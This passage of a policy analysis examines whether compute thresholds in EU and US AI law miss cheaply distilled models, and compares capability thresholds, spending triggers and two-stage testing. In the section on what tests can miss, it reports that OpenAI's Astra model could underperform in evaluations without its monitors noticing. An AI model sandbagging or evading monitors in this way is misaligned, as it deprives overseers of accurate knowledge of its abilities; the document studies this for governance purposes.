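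The choice of factor matters less than whether the base model's compute counts. If it does, the student in the example comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the lowered European line. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples is also above the line, since it started from a base of the same size. Everyone who fine-tuned such a base on a handful of a stronger model's answers would have to comply. If the base model's compute doesn't count, the example comes to at most 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the lowered line. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their remedy would affect few organisations, because fewer than 40 had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024. That reasoning applies to developers who train the student from scratch, but copiers usually download a base model.

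They recognise the difficulty when they discuss ordinary fine-tuning. The Hugging Face website already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, too many for regulators to follow. They therefore suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall in loss, the smallest they consider distinguishable from chance variation, requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more.

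Distillation weakens that derivation, because the scaling law describes more training on ordinary data. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. The student in the example, at 0.6%, is within that range and far below 15%.

### Counting the teacher's training

The remaining option is to count the compute used to produce the teacher toward the student's total. This is the main effect of Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy, and it is the only proposal here that would clearly cover the example student in both the EU and the US. Adding the teacher's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP puts the student above every threshold in the table that counts total compute. However, the Commission's guidelines rule out counting the teacher's compute this way in the EU.

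The rule would also catch many models that nobody means to regulate. Developers train on web pages in bulk, and those pages now contain a good deal of AI-written text. If 1% of an 18-trillion-token training set came from frontier models, that would be 180 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the company in the example collected on purpose. So a minimum number of tokens can't separate the copier from a developer who only downloaded web pages. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

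Dividing the teacher's compute among its users would be fairer to developers with little AI text in their data, but it would fail to catch the company copying the teacher. If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens for all its customers and the company receives 100 billion, the company would be assigned 0.1% of the teacher's training compute. That is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would barely change the student's total.

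A better rule could distinguish deliberate from accidental use, and apply only to developers who query a teacher for training data or buy records of its answers. Regulators would then need proof of where the data came from. They should be able to establish fairly easily that the teacher is above the threshold, especially as New York will publish a list of large frontier developers. Showing that a particular student was trained on the teacher's answers is much harder, because the teacher's provider knows which answers it sent to an account but not whether anyone trained on them.

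Regulators would also have to decide how to count compute when a distilled model is used to train another. If the rule counts only the immediate teacher's own training compute, a copier can avoid it by distilling twice, since the second student learns from a model below the threshold. If the rule counts the compute of every earlier teacher, it also covers models that are several steps removed and perform poorly. A capability test could exempt those weak models, but it would make the compute count largely redundant for distilled models.

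California could consider these proposals in its annual review of SB 53's definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, according to a California Legislature analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the factors it must weigh, including whether developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule based on the teacher's compute does badly on both unless it is limited to deliberate distillation and developers have to name their teachers. Developers could name them in the public summary of training content that the EU already requires. That would help with developers who distil openly, but regulators would still depend on the teacher's provider for evidence to catch one who collected answers through false accounts.

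## How well does training compute identify who holds dangerous capabilities?

The law doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model's total. How much that matters depends on what models below the thresholds can do. Researchers disagreed in 2024 about how well training compute predicts danger. Models released since then allow a rough test, at least for cyberattacks, where government institutes have published comparable results.

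### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want a threshold to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and they cite similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both thresholds are easy to check and quickly rule out most cases, though neither measures harm.

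A compute threshold used as a first filter can flag a harmless model, and the developer then has to do some testing and paperwork. It can also miss a dangerous model that falls below it, and that model may get no outside scrutiny at all. Misses are therefore the more serious error for a first filter, and distillation causes them.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that frontier models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The US threshold of 10²⁶ probably covered no existing models, only larger future ones whose abilities would be hardest to predict. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ also covered existing frontier models. A threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ would have added a margin of safety but also burdened developers whose models might prove harmless.

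### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relation between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods (including distillation) and new architectures. She adds that models can improve by doing more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

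Comparing parameters exaggerates the change, because a small model can train on more text. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Llama-3 8B trained on 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, not a twenty-second. That is still a large change for two models released seven months apart. (Leaderboard scores also say little about dangerous skills, and developers can train towards popular tests.)

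By one estimate, techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and giving the model tools, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Heim and Koessler rely on the same estimate but suggest that regulators could allow for these gains by setting the compute threshold about ten times lower. They expect the techniques to improve most models without changing their ranking much, especially since some work better on larger models.

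This reply is convincing for techniques that any developer can apply to any model. It works less well for distillation, which mainly helps developers who are behind. The developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation narrows the capability gap between large and small training runs instead of improving the models from both.

### Leaders, followers and copiers

Pilz and colleagues explain how capabilities spread with a short chain of functions. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware prices, *f*ₕ, determine how much compute that buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines what performance *p* the compute produces:

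*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance would halve every six and a half months and fall tenfold in about 22 months.

Suppose three developers can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a training run, and a dangerous capability initially costs $100 million. As the cost falls, the second developer can afford it after 22 months and the third after 43. By those dates, the first developer's $100 million buys performance that would originally have cost $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

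This basic version assumes that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumption to allow for API access, released weights and theft. Distillation fits into the same formula as a multiplier *s* on the follower's compute:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*s* × *f*ₕ(*i*))

For the leader, *s* is 1. If *s* is 5 for a follower with a strong teacher, the capability costs the follower $20 million as soon as the teacher goes on sale. The second developer can then afford it after six and a half months instead of 22. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art but can speed up the spread of capabilities, even from closed models.

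The leader's advantage also matters less for some dangers than for others. A follower's model that can break into a badly defended hospital network is dangerous to that hospital even if a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find and fix security weaknesses first. They are less hopeful about biology, where a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

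### Estimates for recent models

Outsiders can estimate the compute behind an open-weight model if the developer publishes enough about it. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek V4* that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token and that it trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took at least

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 6% below the EU's threshold. Two trillion more tokens would have taken it over, and so would a moderately large amount of later training.

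Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. Moonshot hasn't published how many K3 uses per token. If both models used the same share of their parameters per token as V4-Pro and trained on as many tokens, their training compute would be proportional to their size, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3 and 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5.2. The ranges in the table allow for models using 2% to 5% of their parameters per token (DeepSeek's two V4 models use 3.1% and 4.6%) and training on 20 to 40 trillion tokens. None of the three compute estimates includes reinforcement learning or other later training.

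The estimates for DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI. Rahman (2026) cites the GPT-5 estimate in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The cyber results come from AISI's study of open-weight models and its joint test of K3 with CAISI, described earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty | Against 10²⁵ | Against 10²⁶ | Cyber results |
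|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No range given | Below | Below | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8–8.9 × 10²⁴, from assumptions | Probably below | Below | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Minimum, pretraining only | Too close to call | Below | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7–3.4 × 10²⁵, from assumptions | Probably above | Probably below | Beat GLM-5.2 on exploits and the network attack |
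| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No range given | Above | Probably below | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5–2 × 10²⁶, speculative | Above | Unclear | – |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Rated high-precision | Above | Above | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | – | The level that GLM-5.2 matched |

No closed model here has both a compute estimate and comparable cyber results. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has cyber results but no compute estimate. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the thresholds work for the newest closed models, though a regulator can ask developers for the missing figures.

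Existing estimates of training compute vary in quality. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For some closed models, it estimated how much compute a model with the same benchmark scores would normally need. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

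Estimates of training compute based on a model's scores can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are calculated by assuming that it does. A distilled model scores better than its compute would suggest, so this method would tend to overestimate its compute and hide the mismatch.

### Misses and false alarms

Counting a compute threshold's errors requires a definition of "dangerous", and regulators haven't agreed on one. As an illustration, a model could count as dangerous if it does at least as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on one of AISI's two cyber tests. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both meet that definition, and K3 almost certainly does too, since it did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI.

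A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably miss all three models. A threshold of 10²⁵ would probably miss GLM-5.2 and catch K3, while V4-Pro could fall on either side. Doubling the central compute estimate for GLM-5.2 to allow for later training would still leave it below 10²⁵.

By the same standard, all 33 models on Epoch AI's list are probably false alarms. They date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AISI measured V4-Pro's lag from the release of Opus 4.5 later that year, which makes sense only if earlier closed models hadn't reached that level. At a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the only likely false alarms with numerical compute estimates are Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

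This count understates how well the thresholds work, because it compares old models with a recent standard. Several of the 33 were among the most capable models in the world when they came out, and nobody could be sure what they could do until someone tested them. A first filter is meant to prompt those tests. Three others, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, are clearer false alarms for cyber risk because they generate video and can't write attack code.

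A compute threshold is better at identifying the first developer to reach a capability than those who reach it later. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it above the EU's threshold. About four months later, DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of that compute, which put it below the threshold. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. The figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training took little compute.

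The American threshold of 10²⁶ is less reliable even for first creators, since GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship and probably fell below it. (State law may still cover a developer that has trained some other model above the threshold.)

### How much of the error comes from distillation?

Algorithmic progress would cause misses even if nobody copied anything. Suppose the first model with some capability takes *C* FLOP, the compute needed for it halves every nine months, and distillation divides a follower's requirement by *s*. After *t* months a follower needs

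*C* / (*s* × 2^(*t*/9))

The table starts from a first model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the fivefold saving from earlier examples.

| Months after the first model | Compute needed without distillation | Compute needed with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 21 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

A follower could match the first model with less training compute than the EU's threshold only after 21 months, unless it used distillation. In that case, it could match the model with compute at the threshold as soon as the teacher's answers were available.

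On a logarithmic scale, distillation accounts for about three-quarters of the total saving after seven months, half after 21 and a third after 42, as ordinary progress contributes more. If distillation's saving were 2.5-fold instead of fivefold, its share after seven months would be 63%; if it were tenfold, the share would be 81%. Distillation therefore matters most in the first year or so, when a dangerous capability is new and defences are weakest.

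These shares are rough, because the nine-month rate comes from image classifiers and distillation can save much more compute for a single skill. The two causes also overlap, because training on stronger models' answers is one way training methods have improved.

This is hard to apply to a real model such as GLM-5.2. If Claude Opus 4.6 took about as much compute as Opus 4, which is only a guess, it used between 6 and 110 times as much as GLM-5.2. At the nine-month rate, the four months between the two releases would account for a factor of 1.4, leaving a factor of between 4 and 80 unexplained. Distillation could account for some or most of that, but so could better data, more reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, or compute that Anthropic used for abilities the cyber tests don't measure.

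Training compute can also mislead because it leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could perform like one above it if the user lets it compute for longer. This effect has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4, if given 100,000 times its normal computation, might not use most of it well. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ if it uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning.

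At AISI's prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack with Claude Opus costs as much as 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each V4-Pro attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 51%, though a real target might notice the attack long before the last attempt. A threshold that counted the computation used for repeated attempts would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

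Distillation also increases this error. A student model trained on reasoning traces learns to write long traces, so part of its improvement comes from using more compute per answer.

Distributed training may keep a large training run hidden from the regulator. Rahman models runs spread over many small sites and finds that developers could exceed existing thresholds this way without using a large data centre, though the cost rises steeply with scale. Compute remains as good a guide to capability for these runs as for runs in a single data centre. Copying is different because a copier can spend a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning without doing a large run at all.

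Distillation also complicates chip export controls, which the US uses to limit China's access to compute. Anthropic cites copying as a reason not to judge the controls a failure. But copying could make the controls less effective, since a developer who copies needs fewer chips. Both arguments can be partly right. If copying cut the compute needed for training fivefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as if it had half. The controls would still limit how many experiments that developer can run and how many customers it can serve, but they would do much less to keep it from acquiring a single dangerous skill.

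### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would catch more followers, including GLM-5.2 if the central estimate is right. It would also catch Llama-3 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, and Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10²⁴, open-weight models from 2024 that are surely far weaker at cyberattacks. All 33 models on Epoch AI's list would still be above it. If these estimates are roughly right, no threshold based on compute alone can include GLM-5.2 and leave out the two weaker models, because they used more compute.

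Even a fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and that the number added each year will grow. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold, because better algorithms make models below it more capable, and to raise it, because cheaper compute lets smaller companies and universities train models above it. They add that society may adapt to a given capability, for instance by fixing the weaknesses it exploits, so a threshold needn't fall as fast as algorithms improve.

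Separate thresholds for particular fields have worked poorly so far. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker points out that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in risk over earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total. Some biological tools need so little compute that even this threshold would not cover them. Pilz and colleagues note that the first AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations. A lower threshold for cyber skills would cover nearly every capable language model, because those skills come with general programming ability.

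A threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of that run. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of each year's models and combining it with other measures of risk. With Grok-3 as the largest run, a tenth would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 while keeping the number of models manageable, but it would miss all four open-weight models in the table. As the largest runs grow, the threshold would rise further above the compute used to train models that copy their capabilities. A regulator who relied on it would know which developers to ask about new capabilities, but would need another way to find out who has acquired last year's capabilities.

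## Do capability thresholds track dangerous models better?

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it, so it could cover a cheap distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But it only works if someone runs the right test and has the authority to act on the result. The most detailed capability thresholds today are the ones leading AI companies have written for their own models.

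### From a named harm to required safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both start with a harm they want to prevent, describe the ability that would make that harm much more likely, and set safeguards for models that have the ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. The Critical level is for models that create a new kind of threat, which also require safeguards during development.

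Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known types of weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 but below CB-2.

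| | OpenAI, Critical level for cyber | Anthropic, CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic attacks, for instance on military or industrial systems | An event comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| Trigger | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
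| Test | Automated tests, backed by expert investigation | Not specified in advance |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse and against the model's own unauthorised actions, from development onwards | The filters, access controls and security used for CB-1, applied to more uses |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra illustrates the procedure. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. An internal advisory group weighs the scores against other evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits described earlier. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the test material during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown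 flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated it Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted to selected testers.

This decision doesn't depend on training compute, so a student model with the same abilities would also be rated Critical, even if its developer had spent only $4,000 on fine-tuning.

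A capability threshold with a fixed baseline also covers every later model that acquires a dangerous ability, including copies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were instead the best open-weight model available today, the second model to acquire a dangerous ability would seem to add little and might not count.

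### What a test can miss

Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better prompts and tools. To underestimate the model less, it tests with the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses.

Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by making too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 2% of the time. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰). An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic (2026) says that some of its early evaluations didn't use basic techniques such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated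 its models, but a small developer with no specialist testers could easily make larger mistakes.

Distillation adds a problem for open-weight models. OpenAI says testers should fine-tune a model if its developer plans to release the weights, since outsiders will be able to do the same. But a tester in January can't fine-tune it on the answers of a teacher model that comes out in June. An open-weight model could pass every test at release and cross the threshold five months later, when someone trains it on the stronger model's answers. The new student would need its own test, because the original result is little evidence of what it can do.

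A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The tests pushed Astra to evade monitoring, so they aren't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. They do mean that a developer who wanted a low score might be able to train or instruct a model to produce one.

Even with good tests, a threshold may be set in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, criticises OpenAI's High threshold for cyber as vague and too focused on automation. A student model that made human hackers several times faster, but couldn't run an attack by itself, might stay below it. Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but called the assessments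 "more subjective than we would like".

Finally, tests can detect an ability only after it exists. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. The 2025 framework calls for halting development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company continued some Astra work under stricter controls while much of the rest stayed paused, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI itself judged whether those controls were good enough.

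OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. These reviews make OpenAI less likely to be surprised by its own models, but they don't apply to anyone else's models.

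### How the companies treat copying

OpenAI's framework mentions distillation only for the company's own models. It applies to "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model OpenAI distils from one below the High level will ordinarily need no further safety measures. This is reasonable when the same company has tested the teacher and controls the student. The framework's safeguards against malicious users are refusals, monitoring and access restrictions, all meant to stop people from using OpenAI's model to cause harm. OpenAI doesn't consider what a student trained on the model's permitted answers could do.

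For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that attackers won't become much more dangerous "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Collecting answers through an API is a use of the product, so the recommendation could be read broadly to cover distillation. But the measures Anthropic lists are designed to block harmful answers and stop theft. They would do little to stop someone from collecting harmless chemistry answers like those that closed about 40% of the gap in the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

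Both companies defend against copying, but they treat it mainly as a separate problem, which leaves a gap in their decisions about release. According to the forum post, misuse through an API is less worrying because the developer can withdraw the model once it happens. But withdrawing a model doesn't erase the answers that copiers have already saved or the student models they have trained.

A developer could fill this gap with a distillation test. Before releasing a model, it would fine-tune the best available open-weight model, the student, on its own model's permitted answers, and measure the student's dangerous abilities before and after. At the earlier illustrative prices, 4 billion tokens of answers and one round of fine-tuning for a 32-billion-parameter student would cost less than $85,000. A thorough test would also include reinforcement learning, which would add to the cost. If the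 student crossed the High threshold, the developer would know that releasing its model through an API could give others the ability.

Copying can also weaken the original developer's safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the release, announce the change to its requirements, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. So if someone used OpenAI's answers to build such a model and released it without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could have grounds to reduce the safeguards on the original.

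Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for a related reason. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument becomes stronger as others are able to copy leading models faster.

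### One distilled model under different rules

Suppose the student model from the comparison of laws, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of total training compute, can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. That would put it at OpenAI's High level. Its developer spends $30 million a year on R&D compute, earns $10 million in revenue, has no safety framework and plans to release the weights.

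If this developer adopted OpenAI's framework, it would have to test the student model and protect it before release. It couldn't monitor or restrict people who had downloaded the weights, so it would probably have to keep the weights private. But the framework is voluntary, and a developer who wants to release the model has a reason not to adopt it.

The law doesn't close this gap, because it uses compute to decide who must have a framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU rules, covers the models those rules define. The document has capability tiers much like those in the Preparedness Framework, but a model below the legal compute thresholds never reaches them. (It doesn't mention distillation.)

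Governments can test a public model without its developer's cooperation. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, for example, appeared a week after the model's release. Such a test could reveal the student's abilities, and governments could then warn the owners of vulnerable networks. But the test would come too late to keep the weights private, and the institutes would first have to notice the student among many other models. Even at $10,000 a test, checking the 80,000 modified versions of Llama mentioned earlier would cost $800 million.

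A rule could instead apply to developers who spend more than a certain amount. Copying does little to help a well-funded company avoid such a rule, because most R&D spending goes on experiments and unreleased models. By Denain and Wu's estimates, a fivefold cut in the cost of MiniMax's final training runs would have lowered its yearly R&D compute spending only from $141 million to about $115 million. A $100 million threshold would cover MiniMax with or without copying, whereas copying might bring its training compute below a fixed FLOP threshold. The spending threshold would also cover Z.ai, at $216 million, but not the developer in the example, at $30 million.

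Revenue is a worse measure for this purpose because some developers give their weights away and can spread a dangerous ability widely while earning little. The example's revenue is one-fiftieth of the $500 million threshold in New York's law, so the threshold would exclude it.

### Testing in two stages

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and capability tests as the second stage. They would also allow some precautions before the test results are in, as long as the regulator can lift them later. For open-weight models, a temporary hold on releasing the weights would suit, since a developer can't undo a release. Judging by the K3 assessment, a preliminary cyber test might take only days or weeks, though a full test across several fields would take longer.

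A second stage reduces false alarms, but it can't recover a model that the first stage missed. If the trigger selects a share *c* of dangerous models, and the test detects a share *d* of those, then

share of dangerous models caught = *c* × *d*

If the trigger selects 60% of dangerous models for testing and the test detects 90% of those, the rule catches 54% of dangerous models. The student in the example would not be tested if the trigger were 10²⁵ FLOP or $100 million in spending.

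It would help to add a second trigger that requires developers to test any model they deliberately train on answers from a model known to be above a capability threshold. If this selected half of the dangerous models that the first trigger missed, the rule would select 80% of all dangerous models for testing and catch 72%. It would cover the student model in the example if the developer admitted using the answers or someone else could prove it. Download counts could be another trigger for public models, but only after their release.

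| Rule | Does it cover the example? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company framework | Only if the developer adopts one | It tests the model and probably keeps the weights private |
| Government tests of public models | If the testers pick it out | Defenders get a warning after release |
| R&D compute spending above $100 million | No | Nothing |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | Nothing |
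| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, then a test | No | Nothing |
| Deliberate distillation from a dangerous model, then a test | If the developer admits it or someone proves it | The developer must protect the model before release |

OpenAI made a different proposal in December 2026, which InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, describes. Its leaders want shared limits on capability, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *q* is the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

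perplexity = exp(average of −ln *q*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. But perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model splits the same text into twice as many tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, it predicts the text equally well but has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity results are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Many distilled models learn reasoning from their teachers, so perplexity is a poor way to find them.

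### Cost, verification and jurisdiction

Testing can be too expensive for small developers, and Anthropic says that rules should spare them unnecessary work. But a copier may be a small developer. Cheap automated tests could clear most models, so that experts would investigate only those with worrying results. Suppose 1,000 models a year meet the trigger, a first test costs $10,000, and 5% of the models then need a $500,000 investigation. The total would be $35 million, compared with $500 million to investigate every model. A government could pay for the first test, so that a small company would face large costs only if its model seemed dangerous.

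Safeguards can cost much more than the tests that trigger them. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That expense is a strong objection to requiring safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, but a weaker one to requiring them for models that a test has shown to be dangerous.

Regulators also need to know that the developer tested its model honestly. It could test a weaker version, use poor prompts or leave out bad results. Open weights make this easier to check, because an outsider can confirm that the published file is the one the developer tested and then repeat the tests. Closed models are harder to check, because outsiders who test them through an API see only what the safeguards allow and can't be sure which model is answering. Regulators would need either direct access to the weights or testers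 inside the company. Spending is difficult to check too, since private companies usually don't publish filings like those behind the estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai.

Jurisdiction is the hardest objection to answer. A US or European regulator can't easily make a developer abroad submit to a test, but it can bar the company from selling its model locally, or tell local cloud companies and download sites not to host untested models. These measures would influence a company that wants foreign customers, but would do less about weights that people can download from a site elsewhere and run on their own machines. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, though controls on an outside platform may survive.

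Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence so that developers can't gain by moving to the most lenient country. They would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test. The joint British and American assessment of K3 is a small precedent for shared testing, but neither government had to persuade the other to restrict a domestic company's model.

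## What does copying through an API imply for releasing weights openly?

Copying through an API weakens the case for keeping weights secret only somewhat, because a copier gets part of a model's ability after weeks or months of work, while anyone who downloads released weights gets all of it the same day. A copier can also publish the weights of the model they trained, which lets others download the copied abilities.

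### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is hard to estimate because it changes over time. Suppose criminals using today's best tools break into 20 hospitals a year, and a newly released model would raise this to 26. If nobody else would provide the same ability for years, the release adds six break-ins every year. If a copier would have published an equally capable model six months later anyway, the release adds only three in total.

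People draw opposite conclusions from copying because they make different assumptions about that delay. Some say that an API leaks a model's abilities anyway, so withholding the weights protects little. On this view, the six months in the example shrink towards zero. Others say that copying through an API is slow, partial and can be stopped, whereas releasing the weights immediately gives people an exact copy and can't be undone. On this view, the delay is long, and the API copy may never be good enough to cause all six extra break-ins.

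The same discount applies to the benefits of a release. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. If a copy would soon make that possible too, the release only brings the benefit forward. So "it will leak anyway" is a reason to think a release does less good as well as less harm, but it isn't by itself a reason to release.

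### Comparing the two routes

| | Copying through an API | Downloading released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Partial, and very uneven between tasks | Exact |
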